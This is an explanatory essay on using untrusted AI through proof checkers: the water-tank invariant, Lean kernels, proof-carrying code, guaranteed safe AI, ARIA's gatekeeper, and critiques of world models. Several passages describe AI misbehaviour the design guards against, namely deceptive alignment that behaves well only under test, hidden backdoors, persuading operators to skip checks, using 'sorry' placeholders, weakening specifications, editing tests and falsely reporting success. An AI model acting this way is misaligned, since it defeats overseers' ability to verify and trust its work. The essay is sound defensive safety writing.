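# Making untrusted AI useful by accepting only outputs with checked proofs

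## How a small checker can vet the work of an AI nobody trusts

An AI system can be very capable and still give its users no good reason to trust it. It may make mistakes that nobody can spot, or its training may have left it with aims its makers never intended. One proposal for using such a system, based on an old idea from mathematics and computer security, is to require a proof with every answer and have a small, simple program check the proof. Users then have to trust only things they can inspect, chiefly that program and the requirement it checks, and don't need to know what the AI is like inside.

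The generator is a capable but untrusted AI. It produces an output, such as a piece of software or a design for a control system, and a proof that the output meets a safety requirement people wrote beforehand. The checker, a trusted program, reads both and accepts or rejects the output. An accepted output goes into use. If the checker rejects it, nothing the generator produced is released to the operators or put into use. This includes any explanation of why the rejection was a mistake, because an AI that can talk to its operators might persuade them to skip the check.

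### Finding an answer and checking it

This approach depends on checking an answer being much easier than finding one. Suppose someone wants to know whether 8051 is composite, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers. A person who tries the primes in order will go through 22 failed divisions before reaching 83, but a person who already has the pair (83, 97) only needs to multiply once to get 8051. The pair is a certificate, an object that is hard to find but easy to check, and that establishes a claim. It doesn't matter who found the pair or why, because anyone can check the product. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the multiplication still takes a computer far less than a second, while finding the factors can be impractical with every publicly known method.

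The number 8053, on the other hand, is prime. This is a claim about every possible divisor, so no single pair of numbers can establish it. One can still check it by trying all 24 primes up to 89, but most safety claims cover too many cases to check one by one. "This controller will never let the tank overflow" covers every starting level, every pattern of inflow and every minute from now on. A million successful test runs show only that the controller worked in those runs. Covering the rest takes a proof, an argument that holds for all the cases at once. A proof can also serve as a certificate if its author writes it out in steps small enough for a machine to check.

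### The tank

Suppose a tank can hold 100 units of water and starts empty. Water flows in at an uncontrolled rate of up to 3 units a minute. The generator proposes a controller that reads the level once a minute. If the level is 90 or more, the controller opens a drain that removes 5 units over the next minute. Otherwise the drain stays shut. Can the tank ever overflow?

Along with the controller, the generator submits one short statement, that the level is at most 93. This is an invariant, meaning a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. An empty tank satisfies it, so the checker has two cases left to check.

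- The level is below 90. The drain is shut and at most 3 units come in, so the next level is under 93.
- The level is between 90 and 93. The drain removes 5 units and at most 3 come in, so the level falls by at least 2 and the next reading is at most 91.

Either way the next reading is at most 93. The same two cases cover every later reading (mathematicians call this induction), so no reading ever exceeds 93. Even if a minute's whole inflow arrived in one burst before the drain removed any, the level would reach at most 96, which is still below 100.

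These two small sums cover infinitely many possible histories. Anyone could find 93 in this example, since it is just 90 plus 3. In a system with thousands of interacting variables, finding an invariant that works can be the hardest part of the job, and the generator has to do it. If the generator had proposed "at most 91" instead, the checker would have rejected it, because a level of 89.5 can rise to 92.5. The controller would have been just as safe, so a checker can reject a safe output because its proof is bad. The generator then has to try again with a better proof.

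The generator supplies the controller and the certificate ("at most 93"). The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the output. Here it is the rule that the next level equals the current level plus inflow minus drainage, with inflow never above 3. The specification is a formal statement of what the output must or must not do, in this case the requirement that the level never exceed 100. World model, specification and proof are also the three ingredients of guaranteed safe AI, a 2024 proposal.

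In the simplest version, people write both the world model and the specification, and the checker does not test whether either is right. If a storm raises the inflow to 6 units a minute, the proof about the model remains valid, but the real tank overflows within 12 minutes of the level reaching 90. A controller that always kept the drain open would also meet the specification, but the tank would be empty.

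### Proof assistants and kernels

A person can follow the tank argument in English, but a program needs it written in a formal language. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant. Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* names Automath, the work of the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, as the pioneer. Later proof assistants include Isabelle, Rocq (known until 2025 as Coq) and Lean. Leo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and it is now the most popular among mathematicians.

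Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand, which was slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. It also reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so people need some other reason to rely on such a proof.

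Lean treats every proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense, and every proof as an object of that type (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes). Checking a proof is then a more elaborate version of what a compiler does when it stops a programmer from putting text where a number belongs.

One example is a program that reads a list of access decisions, each "allow" or "deny", where a single "deny" overrides everything else. The claim to prove is that the program refuses access whenever the list contains a "deny". Lists can have any length, so the proof uses induction, like the tank's. If the "deny" comes first, the program refuses immediately. Otherwise, the first entry is either another "deny", and the program refuses, or an "allow", and the program moves on to a shorter list for which the claim already holds. The proof takes a handful of lines in Lean.

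Those lines are mostly calls to tactics, programs that search for the small steps and fill them in. Tactics can be complicated and full of bugs, and an AI can write them or replace them. Either way, the result must be a complete low-level proof, and the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, decides whether that proof is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide for people who want to write their own checker, describes the central step. For each theorem, the kernel works out what the submitted proof proves, then tests whether this agrees with what the theorem's author stated. A faulty tactic can waste time, but any faulty proof it produces will fail this comparison.

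That is true only if the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In Lean's logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one accepted proof of a contradiction is enough to prove every other statement, including "this output is safe". Kernels have had errors, and in 2026 AI systems found some of them.

The guarantee also depends on more than the kernel. Everything that must be correct for it to hold makes up the trusted base. ammkrn reproduces a list by Mario Carneiro, one of the founders of Lean's mathematical library, that includes the consistency of Lean's logic, the hardware and the operating system. Anyone who wants to run a program after proving something about it must also trust the compilers that turn it into machine code, because the proof is about the program as written. The list does not include the process that found the proof, which is why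 the proof can come from an untrusted AI.

Vetting an AI's proof takes some care in practice. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are made to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This caution is reasonable because Lean files can run arbitrary code while the system processes them and can change the notation in which a theorem appears. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Freer and Subramanian warn that language models will use such workarounds to get a file accepted, without necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

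The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for hostile submissions. A person writes the theorem's statement in a file the submitter cannot change. Comparator processes the submission in a sandbox, exports the finished proof, runs it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that it proves the theorem in the person's file. This is roughly a working version of the generator and checker arrangement. According to the manual, the user still has to trust the logic, the kernel, comparator itself, the sandbox, and the person to have written the right statement.

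### Why the checker should be small

The usual basis for trusting a kernel is the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to write out its proofs in full, in a form that an independent program can check. This program should be small enough for a person to inspect. Paulson (2022) points out in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that this appeals to a suspicious recipient, who can write the checker personally and then needs to trust only that checker and the rules of the logic.

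Lean meets the criterion. Freer and Subramanian count about 8,000 lines of C++ in its own kernel, and an independent checker, nanoda, does the same job in under 5,000 lines of Rust. One person can read 5,000 lines in a matter of days. Writing such a checker is "not an afternoon project", ammkrn concedes, but a determined amateur can manage it. Having several checkers also helps, because if two people write them separately in different languages, a bogus proof can get past both only through a flaw the checkers share.

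A rival design arose because early computers had little memory. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and full proofs filled it up. Milner designed the successor, Edinburgh LCF, to perform each proof step and then discard it, keeping only the theorem. The programming language's rules ensure that only the kernel can create a theorem. The design works well, and Isabelle descends from it, but it doesn't produce a proof that a sceptic could check independently.

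Paulson thinks the advocates of stored proofs are a little too pleased with themselves. He cares more about whether people can read a proof, partly because a readable proof can expose a wrong definition. This is a fair point about proofs that people write for each other, but it is weaker when an untrusted AI writes a proof millions of lines long. The recipient can't rely on reading a proof of that length, so a stored proof that several independent programs can check becomes much more valuable.

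### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this arrangement in the 1990s to handle code from people they had no reason to trust. Programmers sometimes want to install a small program in the core of an operating system, where it will run fast but where a bad program can corrupt the whole machine. The operating system could check everything the program does, which slows it down, or require a digital signature from somebody reputable. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed a third option called proof-carrying code, in which the program must come with a proof that it is safe.

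The receiving computer's designers published a safety policy, for example that a program may read certain areas of memory and write to fewer. A tool called a verification-condition generator went through the program instruction by instruction and produced a logical formula that, if true, guaranteed the program would never break the policy. The program's supplier had to prove the formula and send the proof with the code. The receiving computer generated the formula again from the code it received and checked the proof against it.

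Recomputing the formula defeats tampering. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula will normally change and the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. A digital signature does not give this assurance of safety because, as Necula and Lee observe, it shows where a program came from, and an unsafe program can be signed as easily as a safe one.

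They tried the idea on four packet filters, short routines that look at each message arriving over a network and decide whether an application wants it. They wrote the filters by hand, in 8 to 47 instructions each, and tuned them for speed. The proof checker was about five pages of C. It checked each filter once, in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, and the filter could then run without further supervision, about ten times as fast as filters under the standard method of the day. For one of the four, the time saved matched the time spent checking after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on their network. Producing a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the software needed no human help, thousands of times as long as checking it.

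These programs were easy, though, because none of the filters contained a loop, a stretch of code that repeats. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, the counterpart of "at most 93", and Necula and Lee's software could not find one. They had to write the invariant themselves for a checksum routine of 39 instructions, and they named this as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. By 1996, then, checking proofs worked reasonably well, but finding them still required people, and a capable AI would take over that work.

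Users also had to trust parts of the system other than the proof checker. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) asked who would verify the verifier. In one implementation, the verification-condition generator alone had 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in it could produce the wrong formula, which the supplier would then prove and the checker would accept. The system also relied on rules about data types that only people had verified.

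Appel's foundational version removes the verification-condition generator. Its designers write down, in plain logic, what each processor instruction does to the registers and memory, and they treat any instruction that would break the policy as having no legal result. A program is then safe if the machine running it can never reach a state with no legal next step. The supplier has to prove everything else from basic axioms of logic and arithmetic, including the methods of reasoning that used to be built into those 23,000 lines. This makes proofs much harder to produce, but the extra work falls on the supplier, whom nobody has to trust.

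In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built the smallest useful trusted base they could, which came to 2,668 lines. An earlier proof-carrying system for Java had needed 36,000 lines, and ordinary Java systems needed between 50,000 and 200,000. They also cite a finding that early Java-enabled web browsers had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the 36,000-line system would have about a dozen such bugs and theirs fewer than one, though this estimate is crude because a line of logic differs from a line of browser code.

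Of the 2,668 lines, 803 are the checking program, and only 167 of those do the actual checking. The other 1,865 define what must be proved. In the terms of the tank example, 1,465 of them are the world model, which describes the Sparc processor the programs were to run on, and 105 are the specification. Most of the rest is logic and arithmetic. Appel and colleagues write that "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem", so the supplier provides the proof but has no control over any of these lines.

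Now that AI can supply the code and proofs, there is much more text that nobody needs to read. *Formally verified 3D CSG*, a project from July 2026, is a program for combining solid shapes, an operation that design software relies on. An AI wrote more than 1,000 lines of code for it and more than 60,000 lines of Lean to prove the code correct. A human reviewer is meant to read only the 93-line specification.

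## The case for relying on proofs instead of trusting the AI

Necula and Lee wanted protection from careless or hostile programmers. Researchers who would apply their arrangement to advanced AI want protection in a harder case, where the programmer is an AI far more intelligent than the people it works for. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the one defence that greater intelligence does not weaken. A superintelligent AI might win every argument with its operators and break into any computer they own, but it could not write a valid proof that 8053 is composite, because 8053 is prime.

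They add that proofs are easy to check. Metamath, another proof assistant, has a 300-line Python checker whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro consider people easier to get past than a proof checker because they expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail them. They therefore want tamper-resistant hardware to check a proof before any dangerous machine acts. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating, so the plot could fail at any of these stages.

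### What testing cannot rule out

The usual alternative is to test an AI before releasing it. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

More testing helps with ordinary mistakes. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, at least while the roads stay as they were during the test. This inference fails if an AI can tell a test from real use. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system detects features that only test environments have and behaves well whenever it finds them. Such a system would get the same results as a safe one, however many tests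 of that kind were run. They support making tests more realistic and studying the AI's internals, but they also warn that somebody could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect.

A proof avoids the problem because it covers every situation the world model allows, whether or not anyone is testing.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a specification, a world model and a verifier together produce. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model must include every future effect that bears on the specification, and should overstate the range of possible effects where it can't be exact. The verifier, which is the checker plus whatever else is used to work out the guarantee, must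 guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

An appendix puts this into symbols. A policy π is a rule that takes the AI's past observations and actions and gives the probability of each possible next action. A world model m takes the current state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the odds are sometimes unknown. In the tank example, the inflow could be anything from 0 to 3 units a minute, and the model assigned no probabilities within that range. The specification ψ turns a policy and a world model into a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the highest chance that the tank overflows within a year. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, say below one in a million.

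This is broader than requiring a proof, since the guarantee may also be an estimate that becomes more accurate the longer a computer works on it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 9, where the verifier establishes a firm upper limit on the chance of failure, best suits a small checker, which they note needs only a few hundred lines of code.

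### The gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed a programme to build something like this with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), calls the system a gatekeeper and describes how it would work. AI models of roughly human ability help experts to write a world model and a specification, and people review every change. Other AI models search for proofs. Meanwhile, a training process turns a powerful AI model into a neural network simple enough to prove things about. This network goes into use only if a formally verified proof checker accepts a certificate for the following claim:

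*For every starting condition C in the set I, the chance of an unsafe course of events is at most p%.*

An ordinary evaluation measures how often an AI gives unsafe answers to a finite list of questions. Here the claim has to hold for every member of the set I, which can be infinite. Dalrymple suggests a sample specification: the chance that the AI's controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.

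The gatekeeper is more than a checker because AI also helps write the world model and the specification, which people wrote alone in the tank example. Human reviewers have to catch any mistakes or tricks in them. ARIA has since changed direction, but the second version of the thesis, by Ammann and also called *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), divides the work between AI and a small, trusted checker in the same way.

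### Five premises

These proposals differ in scope, but they share an argument with five premises.

1. **The checker is sound.** If it isn't, the generator may be able to get a harmful output accepted with a bogus proof.
2. **The specification excludes the harms that matter.** If it doesn't, a harmful output can come with a perfectly valid proof, as when a controller never shuts the drain.
3. **The world model covers the relevant effects.** If it doesn't, the proof is about a world that differs from the real one, as when a storm doubles the inflow.
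4. **The generator can find proofs for useful outputs.** If it can't, the checker rejects everything worth having.
5. **Outputs reach the world only through the checker.** If they don't, the generator can act without proving anything, perhaps through a network connection that somebody forgot to close.

If the checker and specification are correct, the world model is accurate, and nothing bypasses the check, then no output of the generator causes the harms the specification rules out. This holds whatever the generator is trying to do. A hostile AI might refuse to look for proofs, but then its operators would have no outputs to use, just as they would with an incapable AI.

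A failed search therefore only makes the system less useful, but any of the other failures makes it less safe. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building verified checkers, similarly states that rejecting a correct certificate "costs coverage, never soundness".

In practice, failing to find an acceptable proof can still reduce safety. A self-driving car on a motorway can't stop and wait for a better proof, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup system for such cases. Repeated rejections may also tempt the operators to loosen the specification or skip the check.

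The safety premises also have to withstand a hostile generator, which would look for gaps in the specification that an honest supplier might never run into. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* assumes that its agents may weaken a specification until it is trivial, insert commands that skip the proof, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker or report a success that no check supports. Some researchers doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough to meet this standard. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

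### Why the search for a proof can fail

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. If each step offered two choices, a 40-step proof would have about a trillion candidates. Splitting the claim into two parts and proving each in 20 steps would cut the search to about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro put much of their hope in this kind of splitting, which good programmers already do when they divide a large program into pieces and convince themselves that each piece works.

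Better search doesn't remove every limit. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that in any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can check, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. A safety claim can be one of them. For example, a tank controller might also work through every possible proof in Lean's logic, a few each minute, looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it shuts the drain for good and the tank eventually overflows. If the logic is consistent, the controller never finds a contradiction and the tank never overflows. But proving this in Lean would amount to proving in Lean that Lean's own logic is consistent, and Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

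This result is one reason a checker can't fully verify itself. A simpler reason, from *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), is that an error in a self-checking verifier could make it wrongly report that it is correct.

Nobody needs a controller that searches for contradictions, so incompleteness is unlikely to be the main obstacle in practice. Proof length is a bigger problem. Even when a proof exists, no program can calculate from the claim an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, another program could determine whether any claim has a proof by trying every proof up to that limit, which logicians have shown is impossible. After a week of searching, there may be no way to tell whether a proof is an hour away, a century away or nonexistent, so somebody has to decide when to stop the search.

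Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one can settle claims about them by trying every case, but Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that this helps little. A neural network that reads L bits has 2^L possible inputs. For 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, a computer checking a billion inputs a second would need 40 trillion years.

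Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. They rely on the fact that computers have finitely many states and on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of the axioms has a proof. This is why they call provable safety the only path to controllable AI. The inference is sound in principle for a finite machine, but operators never learn that no proof exists, only that nobody has found one. The shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down, and a violation, if there is one, may be just as hard to find. Their argument gives a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every unproved system will eventually be broken.

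### Rice's theorem and the standard reply

Another impossibility result that often comes up in this debate is a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, such as always giving a correct answer. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof. Suppose a program D could always decide whether a controller gives a safe command for every reading. Take any program X, and write a new controller that first runs X to the end and then copies a controller known to be safe. If X finishes, the new controller is safe. If X runs forever, the new controller never gives a command and so fails the test. We could therefore use D to decide whether any program X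 finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every X, so D cannot exist.

Melo and colleagues conclude that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that such conclusions can go too far, because Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable. Even if the theorem does apply to these traits, it doesn't rule out a proof checker, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether arbitrary programs are safe. It checks one proof about one program, and it can reject any number of safe programs without weakening the guarantee.

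The generator doesn't have to work with arbitrary programs. If it can't prove that a design is safe, it can discard the design and write one with a proof in mind. This is the standard reply to Rice's theorem. Melo and colleagues give a version of it themselves, stressing the word "arbitrary" and pointing out that one can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by combining parts and operations that already have proofs.

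The reply answers the objection from Rice's theorem, but it doesn't show that a generator can find proofs for the outputs people want. Sometimes the question is about a fixed object, such as whether an old program has a security flaw or whether a particular molecule is toxic, and the generator can't substitute one that is easier to prove things about. Some skills may also be hard to put into a provable form. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe that a physicist could typically program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their mother.

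Tegmark and Omohundro accept much of this. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. They hope AI will instead translate what neural networks have learned into ordinary code. They concede that an AI might need at least human-level general intelligence to do this with its own knowledge, and that some researchers think it would be too late by then. As an alternative, they suggest having a second AI study the first one's network from outside.

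### A proof about the AI or about each output

An output can be a single answer or a whole control system that will run for years. The proposals differ over which the proof should cover.

One option is to prove something about everything a system will ever do. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI takes this form, because ψ applies to a whole policy. So does the gatekeeper, which certifies a neural network before anyone deploys it. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's similar long-term plan, people would deploy advanced AI only as code with a proof attached. Another AI could write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Neither the gatekeeper nor this plan requires a proof about the generator, because the deployed system is one of the generator's outputs. The generator or its trainers can design that system to be provable. Proving such things directly about the leading AI models is much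 harder, and Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurance about those models' behaviour.

The other option is to leave the AI as it is and demand a proof for each answer or action. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose this, arguing that even an inscrutable AI can be required to prove that its recommended actions are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a proof that "the AI system (or its output)" meets the specification, and elsewhere they describe an AI whose every output needs the verifier's approval. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) discusses Self-Proving Models, a design in which a fixed verifier questions a trained model about each answer it gives. For safety, the verifier must be sound against every possible prover. Usefulness depends on how often the model convinces the verifier, which researchers measure as an average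 over a range of typical inputs.

A proof about one output is usually smaller, but a series of safe steps can still end badly. For example, a car that accelerates for one more second may hit nothing in that second but end up going too fast to stop before a wall. More generally, Melo and colleagues note that a guarantee about each of a model's answers does not carry over to an agent that runs the model in a loop.

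Dalrymple's thesis describes a remedy in a footnote. Before each action, the verifier must certify that a simple backup controller would still very likely bring the system to safety afterwards. If certification fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, already covered by the previous step's certificate. So "the backup can still recover" is an invariant, like "at most 93" for the tank, except for the small chance of failure that the certificate allows.

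*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the software layer that carries out the AI's actions, so it needs no proof about the AI or its individual outputs. The proof assumes that the AI may send any action at all, and shows that the layer still produces only effects that the policy allows. The paper does this for PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building AI agents. Language models wrote the specification and the proof, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked them. This single proof covers any AI that runs inside the framework, however capable it is.

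However, the policy can refer only to what the layer can detect, such as network connections, payments and file deletions. It can forbid payments above a limit, but it can't require a report to be true. The guarantee also depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that everything the AI does to the outside world must pass through the layer. A bug in the underlying operating system can break this condition. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let programs gain privileges they should not have had. It was in the code for nearly a decade before it was disclosed.

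## The objection that the physical world cannot be formalized well enough

The proof about the tank relies on a rule that at most 3 units of water enter each minute, and an engineer can check that rule by looking at the pipe. Nobody has a comparable rule for what a new virus will do in a human body, or for what a crowd will do after reading a false report. Sceptics argue that the most serious AI risks involve bodies and crowds, and that the world model is therefore least reliable for those risks.

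Andrew Dickson made this argument at length in 2024. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, gave a shorter version in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answered both in early 2025, and Omohundro has replied to them separately.

### What engineers can prove today

Dickson starts with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. Dickson notes, in a passage Ammann quotes, that they proved nothing about the physical process of landing, and that a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate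 only from about 50% to 60%.

Self-driving cars are a similar case. Their developers use formal methods on some components, but no manufacturer can prove that a car won't crash. Such a proof would be worth a fortune, so Dickson takes its absence as evidence that producing one is infeasible.

Omohundro replies that the absence is mostly because formal proofs were so expensive that people wrote them only when the stakes were high. He says AI is about to make them cheap. He also expects AI to give attackers so much more power that ordinary engineering standards will no longer be enough. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported that many researchers expected AI to match people with PhDs at proving theorems within about two years.

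That forecast has held up well, as the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. Dickson thinks the harder work comes earlier, when somebody has to describe the world and define harm. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide either of these, and a model of the world written by an AI may contain errors.

More powerful attackers also make the modelling harder. Omohundro gives the example of an engineer who relies on standard formulas for the strength of a building's steel beams. An attacker who tampers with the steel's manufacture can make those formulas wrong for that building, so the model would also have to cover the steelworks.

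### The DNA synthesizer

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesizers to carry a proof of safety. Dickson argues that proving a machine never makes harmful DNA would require predicting the effects of every sequence it can produce, including as a virus and when inserted into a human cell. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, which had about 2 billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years.

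A simulation also requires data on the initial state of the system. In 2024, Google scientists published a 1,400-terabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up more than a billion terabytes.

Hatfield-Dodds says the synthesizer proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds also objects to guaranteed safe AI more broadly, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time studying the threats directly.

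Omohundro says the critics have misunderstood the proposal. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and sign them digitally, and the synthesizer would make only those. The proof would show that no command or tampering can make the machine produce an unsigned sequence. It would require a model of the hardware and of what an attacker can do to it, but no virology. The board could still sign something dangerous by mistake.

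Such a machine would be well worth having, because anyone can now buy a synthesizer without this control for a few thousand dollars. But the proof would show only that the machine obeys the board. Dickson's argument refutes the claim that a proof could certify the DNA itself as harmless, and Omohundro gives up that claim in reply.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the proof describes the actual machine. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These would stop someone from swapping the proof or the design, but they wouldn't reveal a manufacturing defect, so factories would still need inspectors.

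### Bounds instead of exact models

Dickson says that biology and society have no complete set of rules. Omohundro answers that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity give the rules for everything in ordinary experience. But nobody can calculate the behaviour of a living cell from those rules. Engineers use approximations that suit particular materials and conditions, many of which come from measurement.

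A better reply is that a guarantee doesn't need an exact model, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be conservative. Ammann calls this sound over-approximation and gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If the temperature does stay below 50, everything proved from the model holds.

The tank model already works this way. An engineer worried about storms could raise the model's limit on inflow from 3 to 6 units a minute without forecasting the rain. The old controller, whose drain removes 5 units a minute, would then fail the check, and the generator would have to propose a bigger drain. The same method partly answers the complaint about starting conditions, because the proof can cover every starting level from 0 to 90 without anyone measuring the actual one.

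But over-approximation can make a bound much wider than necessary. Suppose a number x lies between 0 and 1, and a program has to bound x − x. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two x's as unrelated can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. Cleverer methods keep track of such connections but take more computing time. Some systems also magnify uncertainty by themselves. If the uncertainty about an object's position doubles at every step, one millimetre becomes more than a kilometre after 20 steps. The bound is still true, but it may be too wide to prove anything useful.

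For this reason Ammann recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as managing an electrical grid or a supply chain.

Ammann also applies the approach to biology. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, one could model every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any would let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, so nobody would need to simulate a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells. Ammann says the test is still too hard for current methods.

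This is a large improvement on simulating 36 trillion cells, but it is sound only if the list of ways into a cell is complete. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that included only the proteins could miss a very common route. A sequence can also do harm without infecting human cells, for example by coding for a toxin or infecting crops. Over-approximation lets a modeller be vague about quantities, but the modeller still has to know which ones matter. An engineer can get a limit on a tank's inflow from the width of the pipe, but nobody knows of a similar limit on the ways a molecule can hurt someone.

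### Estimates, guarantees and monitoring

Dickson would object less to formal models that gave only rough estimates of failure rates, but thinks the advocates are promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann calls the choice between rough estimates and perfection a false one. One can prove, for example, that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. Guaranteed safe AI allows such bounds, so on this point Dickson's criticism does not apply to the proposal.

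However, the 1% has to be based on data. If it depends on how often a valve sticks, somebody has to measure that rate, and the proof only shows that the 1% follows from it. An attacker who can make valves stick will make the measured rate wrong.

Ammann's own example of a good approximation shows how far ordinary practice is from a guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the soft rubber of the bat. Its engineers approximated the rubber with three extra springs, and the robot played well against people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the error, which the engineers could accept because the worst outcome was a lost point.

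Ammann's remedy for such errors is a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to the backup system if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but replied in 2025 that the monitor would be pointless if the designers really had a guarantee. This goes a little too far, because the guarantee depends on the model and it makes sense to keep testing the model. A grid operator who sees an unexpected surge, for example, may have time to disconnect something. But the protection then comes partly from observation, which proofs were meant to improve on, and it works only when the first sign of trouble arrives early enough, so it can't undo the release of a virus.

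Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood areas when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. This complaint is fair. Hatfield-Dodds called the programme vaporware, a product that its makers announce but never deliver, which was harsh on a proposal less than a year old.

### When people are part of the environment

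The difficulty is greatest where the outcome depends on what people think. Dickson's example is a chatbot with a proof that it never misinforms anyone. The same answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, so the modeller wouldn't know whose minds to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

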